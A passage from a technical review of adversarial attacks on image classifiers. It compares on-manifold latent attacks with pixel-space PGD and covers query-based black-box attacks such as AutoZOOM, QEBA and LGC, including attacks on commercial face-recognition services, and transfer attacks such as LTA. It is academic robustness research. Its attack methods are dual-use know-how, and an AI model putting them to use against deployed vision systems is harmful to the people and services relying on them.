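- PGD in the 500 directions with the least variation: 22%
- PGD in all 3,072 directions: 5.27%

Unrestricted PGD was still the strongest attack, as the equal-length result predicts, but on-manifold directions beat an equal number of off-manifold ones. This seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues, who found that off-manifold attacks need much smaller changes, but they compared 128 on-manifold directions on CIFAR-10 with all of the remaining 2,944.

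An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that each of the 500 directions with the most variation contributes 2 to the squared length of the gradient, and each of the other 2,572 contributes 1. The total is 3,572. An attack's gain per unit of L2 length is then the square root of its directions' share of the total:

| Directions the attack can use | Gain relative to unrestricted PGD |
|---|---|
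| 500 with the most variation | 53% |
| 500 with the least variation | 37% |
| All 2,572 outside the first 500 | 85% |

A single on-manifold direction helps the attacker more than a single off-manifold one, but there are far more off-manifold directions. Shamir and colleagues measured perturbations that fit this pattern on MNIST and ImageNet, where the on-manifold parts were longer than those of random perturbations. On CIFAR-10 they were shorter, which doesn't fit the pattern.

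The study's restricted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier are harder to use as evidence. With 1,000 directions, the reported accuracies are 58.74% and 66.43%, but it is unclear from the wording which figure is for the on-manifold directions. Both are below the 73.22% reported for unrestricted PGD. A restricted attack cannot beat the best unrestricted one under the same budget, so either the settings differed or the unrestricted attack missed perturbations it could have found.

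The study's theory also predicts that off-manifold perturbations raise the loss more than on-manifold ones of the same size. In its simplified model, each class has a bell-shaped distribution, and the loss divides the squared distance from the class mean by the variance in each direction. If the images lie exactly on a flat surface, the variance perpendicular to it is zero, so even a tiny step off the surface makes the loss infinite. The researchers conclude that PGD tends to perturb images in these off-manifold directions, and that training on its examples does not fix on-manifold weaknesses. This is a reason to test with both attacks, but it doesn't make the latent attack more efficient.

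Zheng compared PGD with a latent attack that used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, testing both on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. PGD ran for 50 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 10 levels (an L∞ limit). The latent attack ran for 30 steps with no limit on pixel changes. The targets were two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and FocalNet, and a transformer, ViT-B.

| Target | Accuracy with no attack | FGSM | PGD | Latent attack |
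|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 39.8% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| FocalNet | 84.7% | 42.2% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| ViT-B | 74.1% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

PGD did slightly better on two targets, and the latent attack did better on one, by a single picture in 1,000. Both attacks nearly always succeeded, so we can't tell from these results which needs the smaller change. PGD stayed within a strict pixel limit, while one of Zheng's latent examples has an L∞ change of 0.82, or 209 levels. Zheng argues that this change is almost invisible, which is a claim about how people see the picture rather than about pixel size. Both PGD and the latent attack clearly beat FGSM on all three targets.

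### Training on latent attacks

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data and labels them correctly. The on-manifold version in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* encodes each training picture xₙ to zₙ, looks for the latent offset ζ that raises the loss most, and trains the classifier on the decoded result:

minimise over θ: Σₙ max L(θ, D(zₙ + ζ), yₙ), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

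For the computer-generated letters, this training lowered the error rate on unaltered pictures, especially when training data was scarce. Random latent offsets weren't effective, so the benefit came from choosing difficult offsets. The method also helped on handwritten characters, but the benefit faded on pictures of clothing and faces, where the generative models were less accurate.

The decoder also has to preserve the class. When the researchers used one decoder for all classes instead of a separate one for each, the latent attack sometimes produced a picture of a different character that still had the old label. Training on these mislabelled pictures slightly raised the error rate, even with a smaller latent limit of 0.1.

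On-manifold training did not make the classifiers more robust to pixel-space PGD. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, classifiers trained on latent examples had accuracies of only 2.1%, 3.2% and 0.03% under this attack. A plausible explanation is that the training makes the classifier's output stable along the decoder's surface, but does not directly make it stable in the much larger set of directions away from the surface, which PGD can still use.

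The effect of latent training on accuracy for unaltered images again seems to depend on the generative model. With StyleGAN, a powerful image generator, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.1% on ImageNet. With simpler VAEs, it fell from 91.8% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.3% to 45.2% on CIFAR-100. The data sets and training settings also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the generator.

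Training on both kinds of example gave some protection against both attacks:

| Data | No attack | PGD in pixel space | PGD in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

On all three data sets, pixel-space robustness was close to that of classifiers trained only on pixel-space PGD examples. Training against one of these attacks may therefore give no protection against the other.

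### Whether leaving the surface causes adversarial examples

According to the off-manifold explanation, adversarial examples exist because a classifier learns only from images on or near the manifold. Training barely constrains its outputs elsewhere, so a small step off the manifold can change the predicted label.

Shamir and colleagues propose a specific version of this, the Dimpled Manifold Model. Early in training, the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another, moves close to the manifold. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training picture on the correct side. The classifier's scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold because this lets shallow dimples separate the classes. A small step in that direction is then enough to cross the boundary.

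They illustrate both phases with small networks trained on two- and three-dimensional data, where the boundary can be drawn. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits their model but doesn't directly show the dimples.

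*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* gives a mathematical argument for why the loss changes most steeply perpendicular to the image manifold. If a well-trained classifier has the same loss everywhere on the manifold around an image, the loss gradient there must be perpendicular to the manifold, and the latent gradient Jᵀg must be zero. On-manifold attacks do find errors, so real classifiers meet this condition only approximately.

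The curve experiment in *When adversarial examples are excusable* adds direct evidence. The researchers retrained the classifier with random noise on every picture, which spreads the training data into the space around the surface. This raised accuracy under the pixel-space attack with an L2 budget of 0.15 from 12.86% to 92.84%. Consistent with this, doubling the width and height of the pictures, which adds pixel dimensions without making the code longer, made classifiers trained without noise more vulnerable in pixel space. The best latent attack, by contrast, reduced accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%.

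The main objection is that leaving the manifold may be a side effect. Nearly every direction in pixel space leads away from a low-dimensional manifold, so perturbations would leave it even if the classifier treated all directions alike. On MNIST and ImageNet, PGD's perturbations were less perpendicular to the manifold than random ones would be. The noise experiment has a similar weakness, because training with noise also makes the classifier's scores change more gradually, which could improve robustness whether or not the manifold matters.

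Another objection comes from an experiment published by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, which Shamir and colleagues discuss in a simplified form with pictures of cats and guacamole. Gradients from a first classifier are used to turn each cat picture into an adversarial example that it labels "guacamole", and each guacamole picture into one that it labels "cat". A second classifier is then trained only on these altered pictures, with the wrong labels, yet it labels many unaltered test pictures correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain real features of the target class that people do not notice. If so, adversarial examples exploit useful patterns and are not just accidents in a region the classifier never learned about.

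Shamir and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Suppose that unaltered pictures lie at height 0 and that the first classifier labels pictures above its boundary "cat". This boundary is at −1 beneath the cats and at +1 above the guacamole. The attack moves cats down to −2, where they are labeled "guacamole", and guacamole up to +2, where it is labeled "cat". The second classifier is trained on these altered pictures. If its boundary passes one unit from them, it lies at −1 beneath the original cats and at +1 above the original guacamole. This is nearly the same place as the first boundary, so the second classifier labels unaltered pictures correctly.

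This explanation shows that the result is compatible with the off-manifold view, but it doesn't rule out hidden features. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. They also leave open why adversarial examples often fool several classifiers. Hidden features shared by the classifiers could help explain this.

The distance measurements show that the nearest errors usually lie off the surface, at least for the classifiers tested, but not why the classifiers are so sensitive there. Most of these classifiers are small or old by current standards. The closest recent evidence is Peng and colleagues' 2025 alignment scores for face classifiers, which were close to chance but rose with a different training objective. The extra distance a latent attack needs can therefore differ between two classifiers trained on the same data.

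## Results when gradients are estimated from queries

A latent attack has no advantage in pixel distance when it uses exact gradients, but it can have one when gradients are estimated from queries, because the gradient for a short latent code has fewer components to estimate than the gradient for a full image. In published experiments, attacks that search a smaller space usually reach a given perturbation size with fewer queries. There is less evidence that the smaller space has to come from a trained decoder.

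### Estimating a gradient from random probes

The simplest method changes one pixel value at a time. Let eᵢ be a change of 1 in pixel value i alone, and let h be a small number:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Estimating a gradient one pixel value at a time takes two queries per value. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that a single gradient for a 299 × 299 colour picture therefore takes 536,406 queries. An attack like PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

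A random probe changes all the pixel values at once. Let u be a random direction of length 1 and β a small number:

estimate = u · (L(x + βu) − L(x)) / β

The fraction is the slope of the loss along u, so the estimate is the part of the gradient that points along u. The attacker can average the estimates from B directions, which takes B + 1 queries because all the estimates use the same L(x). With a single direction, a step takes two queries instead of two per pixel value. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) attributes this reduction to AutoZOOM.

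Both formulas use the value of the loss, so the target has to return confidence scores.

### Why the error grows with the number of dimensions

Take the four-pixel gradient g = (3, 1, 0, 2) and probe it along four perpendicular directions of length 1.

| Probe direction | Slope | Squared slope |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 3 | 9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 | 2 | 4 |

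The squared slopes add up to 14, the squared length of g. They would add up to the same total for any full set of perpendicular directions, by Pythagoras' theorem. One probe therefore recovers a quarter of the squared length on average, and all four recover g exactly.

In n dimensions, one random probe recovers an average of 1/n of the true gradient's squared length, so B perpendicular probes recover B/n. Random probes are almost perpendicular when n is large. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is the square root of the recovered share, or about √(B/n).

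A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a gradient estimated from 100 probes has a cosine similarity of about 0.026 with the true gradient. A short step along this estimate raises the loss only 2.6% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. With ten times as many dimensions, the attacker needs ten times as many queries to keep the same accuracy.

### What a smaller search space gains and loses

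If all the probes come from a k-dimensional space, the cosine similarity becomes the alignment score times √(B/k), as with a linear decoder. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports an alignment score of 0.5 after reducing 150,528 dimensions to 9,408. A random space of that size would score 0.25.

The next table uses these figures to compare the two searches as the number of queries grows. It assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the attack, so that earlier queries remain useful, and that the target returns exact scores.

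| Total queries | Cosine similarity, all 150,528 dimensions | Cosine similarity, 9,408 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 9,408 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 37,632 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 150,528 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Searching the smaller space makes the gradient estimate twice as accurate as searching the full space, until the attacker has probed all of the smaller space's dimensions. After that, more queries can't improve the estimate, because the smaller space contains only half of the gradient's length. The full search reaches the same accuracy at 37,632 queries, which is the squared alignment score times 150,528. In a real attack, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the full search can catch up at a different point.

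The smaller space also limits how small the final perturbation can be. If the classifier's boundary is flat near the photograph, an alignment score of 0.5 makes the perturbation at least twice as long as the shortest one, however many queries the attack makes. A smaller search space should therefore help most when the attack can make few queries and hurt when it can make many.

### AutoZOOM

AutoZOOM, the 2018 attack by Tu and colleagues, applies this idea to targets that return scores. It submits the picture x₀ + D(δ′), where x₀ is the photograph and δ′ is a short list of numbers that the attack searches for. The decoder D can be the second half of a trained autoencoder or bilinear upscaling, which interpolates a small grid of numbers up to the size of the photograph.

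The attack uses the optimiser Adam to minimise the squared L2 distance from x₀ plus a weighted loss for the label the attacker wants. It begins with one random probe per step, which gives a crude gradient estimate but needs only two queries. Once a picture fools the classifier, the attack can average several probes per step to shrink the perturbation. Averaging more than four probes brought little further benefit.

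Tu and colleagues compared AutoZOOM with ZOO, a 2017 attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. They ran targeted attacks against Inception-v3, a Google image classifier, using 50 ImageNet photographs. Every attack searched over 3,072 values instead of the photograph's 268,203.

| Attack and decoder | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Mean distortion at first success (× 10⁻⁵) | Mean queries to reach a distortion of 20 × 10⁻⁵ |
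|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, upscaling | 76% | 2,226,405 | 4.3 | 2,296,294 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 17.2 | 1,613,078 |
| AutoZOOM, upscaling | 100% | 14,229 | 12.6 | 15,064 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 13.6 | 14,915 |

AutoZOOM with an autoencoder needed 99.4% fewer queries than ZOO with upscaling. Almost all of this saving comes from AutoZOOM's random probes, since AutoZOOM also needed 99.4% fewer queries than ZOO when both used the same upscaling and number of dimensions.

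To measure the effect of the smaller space separately, Tu and colleagues also ran AutoZOOM on the full set of pixel values. The autoencoder reduced the number of queries by 35% to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by at least 95% on ImageNet, where the full search did not succeed within 200,000 queries. In their theory, the number of steps should grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, which would predict savings of 75%, 94% and 99% respectively. The savings on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were smaller than predicted, as one would expect if the decoder leaves out part of the useful gradient.

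AutoZOOM used fewer queries than ZOO but made larger perturbations. With an autoencoder, its average distortion at the first success was 3.2 times ZOO's. If the reported distortions are squared distances, as in the attack's objective, the perturbations were about 1.8 times as long. Part of the difference may come from averaging over different images, since ZOO's average leaves out the 24% of its attacks that failed.

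### What the learned decoder adds over upscaling

The choice of decoder had much less effect than the choice of estimator. The next table gives the mean number of queries AutoZOOM needed for its first success, with the same initial weight on the loss in each test.

| Data | Numbers searched | Upscaling | Autoencoder | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 196 of 784 | 612 | 510 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 192 of 3,072 | 624 | 259 | 58% |
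| ImageNet | 3,072 of 268,203 | 14,229 | 13,525 | 5% |

The autoencoder helped most on CIFAR-10, but the reported distortion there was also about 27% higher. At equal distortion, the result depended on the initial weight. With a weight of 10, the autoencoder needed more queries than upscaling (991 versus 835), but with a weight of 1 it needed fewer (346 versus 1,006). On ImageNet, the saving at equal distortion was 1%, which is too small to mean much with 50 photographs.

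Tu and colleagues expected a learned decoder to help because a perturbation aimed at a particular class can faintly resemble that class. A decoder trained on photographs has learned to produce such shapes. Conditions in the ImageNet test were favorable to the decoder, since its training pictures came from the same ten classes as the attacked photographs and the target labels. An attacker who doesn't know the classes in advance could gain even less from the decoder.

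Upscaling also avoids the offset D(0), which the optimiser has to remove or work around when the decoder is learned. Tu and colleagues recommend the upscaling version for practical robustness tests because it needs no training.

### QEBA and attacks that see only labels

When a classifier returns only labels, the usual pixel-space attack is HSJA (HopSkipJumpAttack). It starts from a picture that the classifier labels as the attacker wants and moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary where the label changes. There it averages random probes, each given a positive or negative sign according to its label, as LGC does. It then takes a step along the average and returns to the boundary. Every picture it keeps is adversarial, so researchers measure progress by how small the perturbation is.

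A label gives only the sign of each slope, but the gradient estimate loses little accuracy. By the theorem in *QEBA*, in a space of many dimensions, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.8 times the value for exact scores. About 57% more probes make up the difference. The result holds only if the picture is on the decision boundary, since all the probes get the same label elsewhere, and if the probes are small enough that the boundary is nearly flat across them.

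QEBA follows the same loop as HSJA but takes its probes from a smaller space. Li and colleagues tried three kinds:

- bilinear upscaling of a 56 × 56 grid for each colour
- the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of smooth waves
- the main directions of variation in 280,000 gradients from five other classifiers, found with principal component analysis

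Each space has 9,408 dimensions. With 100 probes and an alignment score of 0.5, the paper gives an expected cosine similarity of about 0.06, but its formula gives 0.04. The lower figure is still twice the 0.02 for the full pixel space.

The experiment used 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-18 classifier. An attack counted as successful if its perturbation's mean squared error was below a set limit. The table converts the two stricter limits to L2 distance.

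| Queries | L2 limit | HSJA | Upscaling | Low frequencies | Gradient directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.3 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 12.3 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 12.3 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 3.9 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

Attacks in all three smaller spaces beat HSJA by a wide margin. After 20,000 queries, HSJA had almost caught up at the looser limit but was still about 40 percentage points behind at the stricter one. The experiment stops too early to show the crossover, which the flat-boundary estimate puts near 38,000 queries.

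The gradient directions did no better than upscaling, although finding them requires gradients from five other models. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients may be too few for a space of 150,528 dimensions. Each pair of pictures accounts for two percentage points, so most of the differences between the three spaces are too small to rank them.

Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, with one pair of pictures for each. QEBA's perturbations were smaller and smoother than HSJA's. On Face++, HSJA's barely shrank after more than 6,000 queries. Uploading a picture rounds it to 8 bits, which alters the small probes. Li and colleagues therefore round each picture themselves and average the changes that remain, so that the average uses the probes the service actually received.

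### Nonlinear projection

The 2021 attack based on nonlinear projection replaces QEBA's fixed space with the outputs D(v) of a trained decoder. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, calls it NonLinear-BA and describes it as HSJA's loop with autoencoders, VAEs or GANs supplying the probes. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real samples.)

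A curved decoder gives the attacker more freedom than a flat space with the same number of dimensions, because the average of several outputs may not be an output. For example, the toy decoder D(v) = (v, v²) maps the codes 1 and −1 to the probes (1, 1) and (−1, 1). If the first gets a plus sign and the second a minus sign, their average is (1, 0), which the decoder can't produce from any code.

In the same example, both probes have 1 as their second value. If that shared change alone decides the label, both probes get the same sign and the average is (0, 1) or (0, −1), which gives no information about the first value. Upscaling avoids this problem because reversing the sign of the code reverses the whole probe. An attacker with a trained decoder can reduce the problem by subtracting the average output from every probe before querying.

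QEBA's theorem assumes a flat space with perpendicular directions of length 1, so it doesn't directly apply to a nonlinear decoder. It doesn't quite apply to bilinear upscaling either, because the patterns from neighbouring grid points overlap. A later attack, PSBA (Progressive-Scale based projective Boundary Attack), combines estimation strategies from QEBA and NonLinear-BA.

### Searching latent codes with labels

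Latent-HSJA searches entirely in latent space. It runs HSJA on the latent codes of StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces, and submits the decoded faces themselves as queries. Khine and colleagues compared it with ordinary HSJA on celebrity photographs, using a similarity score called SIM that is higher when the pictures are more alike.

| Task | Attack | SIM at 1,000 queries | SIM at 5,000 queries | SIM at 10,000 queries |
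|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | HSJA | 0.569 | 0.728 | 0.821 |
| Identity | Latent-HSJA | 0.719 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Gender | HSJA | 0.621 | 0.780 | 0.840 |
| Gender | Latent-HSJA | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.824 |

Latent-HSJA led early but then stalled, and HSJA had overtaken it by 10,000 queries on both tasks. This pattern is what we would expect from a smaller search space, but the reconstruction error left by full decoding could also explain it. Latent-HSJA still had the better LPIPS score at 10,000 queries (0.053 against 0.067 on the identity task).

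An attacker can also search latent space without estimating a gradient. In *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, Wang and Cullina add random noise to a photograph's latent code, use a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, to predict the clean picture, and query the label of this prediction. They try up to 50 noise samples until one changes the label. The attack then makes small random adjustments to that noise, keeping those that bring the picture closer to the original without restoring the label. Finally, it removes the noise completely and checks the label again.

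If the correct label has returned, the attack repeats the process, with less noise in later rounds. The default settings allow five rounds of about 100 queries each, so a full search takes roughly as many queries as five of QEBA's gradient estimates. Wang and Cullina want natural-looking edits, so they place no limit on the change in pixels. Their success rate therefore can't be compared with the L2 results for HSJA or QEBA.

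### LGC against pixel-space attacks

The most detailed comparison is Khine and colleagues' test of their own attack, LGC (May 2026), which uses residual superposition. For each classifier, they attacked 200 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly. The baselines include CGBA, the pixel-space attack from which LGC takes its semicircular search. The table gives the mean L2 distance for untargeted attacks.

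| Classifier | Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LGC | 7.31 | 3.86 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| ResNet-50 | HSJA | 29.00 | 15.36 | 8.58 | 4.66 |
| ResNet-50 | CGBA | 23.05 | 18.19 | 13.92 | 9.45 |
| VGG16 | LGC | 12.05 | 6.37 | 4.09 | 3.08 |
| VGG16 | HSJA | 12.72 | 6.45 | 3.94 | 2.55 |
| VGG16 | CGBA | 13.49 | 8.99 | 5.99 | 3.57 |
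| ViT | LGC | 11.04 | 5.58 | 3.89 | 3.10 |
| ViT | HSJA | 28.58 | 12.98 | 7.50 | 4.61 |
| ViT | CGBA | 13.22 | 5.53 | 2.96 | 1.71 |

On ResNet-50, LGC produced clearly smaller perturbations than the pixel-space baselines at every query budget. After 10,000 queries, its mean distance was 2.38, compared with 4.66 for HSJA, the best of those baselines. A distance of 2.38 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.6 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. LGC also produced smaller perturbations on DenseNet121 (2.32, compared with 3.25 for Sign-OPT, another label-only attack) and on both classifiers for the Places365 scene dataset.

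On ViT, LGC led at 1,000 queries, with 11.0 against 13.1 for CGBA-H, a variant of CGBA. CGBA drew level at about 2,500 queries and finished far ahead, at 1.71 against LGC's 3.10. LGC also fell behind on VGG16, where Sign-OPT reached 2.29. On a ViT trained to resist adversarial examples, LGC was ahead of all the pixel-space attacks at 1,000 queries but finished at 3.30, behind CGBA-H at 2.84.

On VGG16 after 10,000 queries, CGBA had a lower median distance than LGC (1.41 versus 2.46) but a higher mean. CGBA therefore found small perturbations for most photographs and very large ones for a few. LGC's advantage over CGBA on VGG16 is that it avoids these very large perturbations.

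For targeted attacks, Khine and colleagues emphasise the comparison with CGBA. On the Places365 ResNet-50, LGC reached a distance of 10.2 after 10,000 queries, while CGBA reached 83.1, about eight times as much. But CGBA had barely improved from 88.3 at 1,000 queries, so it is a poor baseline. HSJA reached 28.4, 2.8 times LGC's distance, though some of LGC's starting codes may have been tuned with gradients.

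### Whether the ViT reversal fits the trade-off

A smaller search space should produce an early lead followed by a plateau. Between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, LGC's distance fell by 16% on ResNet-50 and 20% on ViT, while HSJA's fell by 46% on ResNet-50 and CGBA's by 42% on ViT. If Sign-OPT and LGC kept improving at their latest rates on ResNet-50, Sign-OPT would overtake LGC between 20,000 and 40,000 queries. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that LGC's lead over Sign-OPT on ResNet-50 may also depend on the query limit.

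The number of dimensions can't explain the ViT result by itself, because CGBA doesn't search the full pixel space either. Khine and colleagues restricted it to low frequencies with a reduction factor of 4. If the factor applies to each side of the picture, as in QEBA, CGBA searches 9,408 dimensions. They don't state the length of LGC's code, but its autoencoder is based on VGG16, and the convolutional part of a standard VGG16 turns a picture of this size into 25,088 numbers. LGC may therefore have searched more dimensions than CGBA, which overtook it.

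Differences in alignment are a more likely explanation. HSJA, which searches all the pixel values, did almost equally well on ResNet-50 and ViT (4.66 and 4.61), while CGBA improved from 9.45 on ResNet-50 to 1.71 on ViT. The low frequencies CGBA searches therefore seem to suit this ViT much better than ResNet-50. LGC still beat both full pixel-space attacks on ViT, including Sign-OPT at 4.30, so the reversal there was between two reduced spaces. VGG16 shows the original trade-off more clearly, because the attacks that overtook LGC in mean distance were HSJA and Sign-OPT, which both search the full pixel space.

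Another possible reason for LGC's plateau is that it minimises distance in latent space instead of pixel space, which more queries would not correct. Changing the autoencoder made little difference. A version based on ResNet-50 finished at 3.23 on ViT instead of 3.10.

The targeted results on ViT are consistent with either explanation. Targeted perturbations are larger and take longer to shrink, so an attack reaches its limit later. LGC was still ahead after 10,000 queries in the targeted ViT attacks, at 6.34 compared with 10.7 for HSJA and 13.7 for CGBA.

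LGC uses CGBA's search, so the main difference between them is that LGC replaces a fixed low-frequency space with a learned decoder. LGC's mean distance was a quarter of CGBA's on ResNet-50 but nearly twice CGBA's on ViT. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the decoder's effect, because the codes may differ in length and the same probe size of 0.0002 isn't equivalent in the two spaces. A tester with copies of both classifiers could check the alignment explanation by projecting the classifiers' gradients onto the low frequencies and onto the decoder's patterns, then comparing the scores.

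## Results on models the attacker has never queried

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict definition of a transfer attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the surrogate and sends the target no queries while building the attack. Because the two models have different gradients, a direction that is slightly less effective against the surrogate may be more effective against the target. Researchers have reported some of the largest gains for latent attacks in this setting, but these attacks often change the image more than the pixel-space attacks they are compared with.

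### Why smooth changes may carry over

A picture can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves make up its fine texture. A decoder that produces smooth changes mostly alters the low frequencies.

Smooth changes may transfer partly because many classifiers resize a picture before they process it. For example, if a target averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, the perturbation (8, −8, 8, −8) becomes (0, 0) and never reaches the classifier. The smoother perturbation (8, 8, −8, −8) has the same L2 and L∞ norms but becomes (8, −8).

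Classifiers may also have more in common at low frequencies. *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) speculates that low-frequency perturbations stay closer to natural images and depend less on the exact shape of one model's decision boundary.

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured which frequencies in adversarial pictures cause errors in convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across a picture, and vision transformers, which relate patches of the picture to one another. They made adversarial pictures using each classifier's own gradients, removed the high frequencies, and then gradually restored them. With only the lowest frequencies, the CNNs were about equally accurate on adversarial and ordinary pictures. As higher frequencies were restored, their accuracy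 on the adversarial pictures rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. The transformers already had a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between ordinary and adversarial pictures at low frequencies.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) likewise argues that transformers trained on the same data rely on low and middle frequencies. Much of the perturbation from a pixel-space attack built on a CNN may therefore be fine texture that a transformer largely ignores. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Chen and colleagues' filtering test did not involve transfer.

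Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested transfer in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, using the same L∞ budget of 16/255 for every untargeted attack. They restricted perturbations to an equal number of low, middle, high or randomly selected frequencies. The low-frequency attack always beat the other restricted attacks, so having fewer dimensions to search does not explain its success. It transferred better than an unrestricted attack to defended models, but not between undefended classifiers, and its changes were visible at this budget. All the classifiers were CNNs, so the test provides no evidence about transformers.

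Other experiments are also evidence against a general low-frequency advantage. On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier with perturbations made on a separately trained copy. The success rate was 38.1% when the perturbations could use all 32 × 32 frequencies and 20.0% when they were limited to the lowest 4 × 4. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested transfer between an ordinary classifier and classifiers trained on blurred pictures. Perturbations transferred less in both directions as the blur got stronger.

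An attacker can also get smooth perturbations without a decoder. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) adds a preference for locally smooth perturbations to MI-FGSM, an iterated FGSM that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the smoothed version transferred better at every perturbation budget from 4/255 to 14/255. At 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, it also transferred better than plain MI-FGSM did with a budget 2/255 larger. A latent attack therefore has to beat a smoothed pixel-space attack before its advantage can be attributed to the decoder.

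### Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar and colleagues made the strongest published claim for latent transfer in March 2026, when they released Latent Transfer Attack (LTA). LTA raises the surrogate's loss on randomly resized and cropped copies of the decoded picture, and every ten steps it blurs the accumulated change in the latent code to suppress small artefacts.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and nine target models, including the surrogate. The table gives success rates with a ResNet-50 surrogate. P2FA and BFA are pixel-space attacks that disrupt the surrogate's internal features.

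| Attack | Four unseen CNNs | Four transformers | All nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 90.9% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 83.4% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 83.9% |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 51.1% |
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% | 52.2% |

Shaar and colleagues name P2FA as the best baseline, at 83.4%. They report an average of 82.7% for BFA, but its nine individual results average 83.9%, slightly above P2FA.

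LTA's lead comes entirely from the transformers. On ViT-B/16, for example, it succeeded on 71.3% of pictures and BFA on 49.5%. On the unseen CNNs, it did worse than both P2FA and BFA. This fits the frequency results. Low-frequency perturbations gave no advantage in 2019 when transferred between undefended CNNs, and transformers seem more sensitive to them. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, LTA's overall lead over P2FA was only 1.8 percentage points. LTA also had the highest success rate against each of the five kinds of defence in the study.

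To see whether the perturbations were smooth, Shaar and colleagues computed the frequency spectrum of the difference between the original and altered versions of 100 pictures. LTA's changes were more concentrated in the low frequencies than those of any baseline. The decoder may not be the only cause, because LTA also blurs the latent change repeatedly, which shifts the perturbation toward low frequencies. The spectrum shows how the perturbation's energy is distributed, but not which frequencies fool the target models. Removing the low frequencies from finished perturbations and classifying the pictures again could test that.

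People often noticed the changes even though they were smooth. Eight people looked at pictures one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the untouched pictures to be original, compared with 57.0% of the pictures modified by DiffAttack, 19.2% by GI-FGSM, 19.0% by LTA and 11.5% by P2FA. Shaar and colleagues treat the result as a rough indication because the group was small.

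LTA took about 38 seconds per picture, compared with 23 for P2FA and 2 for BFA. A tester could run BFA on roughly 18 pictures in the time LTA takes for one.

### How much of LTA's lead comes from larger changes

With the ResNet-50 surrogate, LTA's average PSNR was 22.26 decibels, below the 24.05-decibel minimum that its nominal budget of 16/255 allows. P2FA's average was 26.92 decibels. These averages correspond to root-mean-square pixel changes of 19.7 levels for LTA and 11.5 for P2FA, so LTA's perturbations were about 1.7 times as large.

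LTA's soft penalty is too weak to enforce the budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the penalty is 10 times the average amount by which pixel changes exceed the budget. A root-mean-square change of 19.7 levels means an average change of at most 19.7 levels, so the penalty would be at most 10 × 19.7/255, or 0.77, even with a budget of zero. The cross-entropy loss rises by 0.77 whenever the surrogate's probability for the correct label falls by a little more than half, so an attack that keeps lowering this probability can easily outweigh the penalty. This explains why changing the nominal budget from 4/255 to 32/255 had almost no effect on success.

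Shaar and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed. The typical change in the last column is the root-mean-square change that corresponds to the average PSNR.

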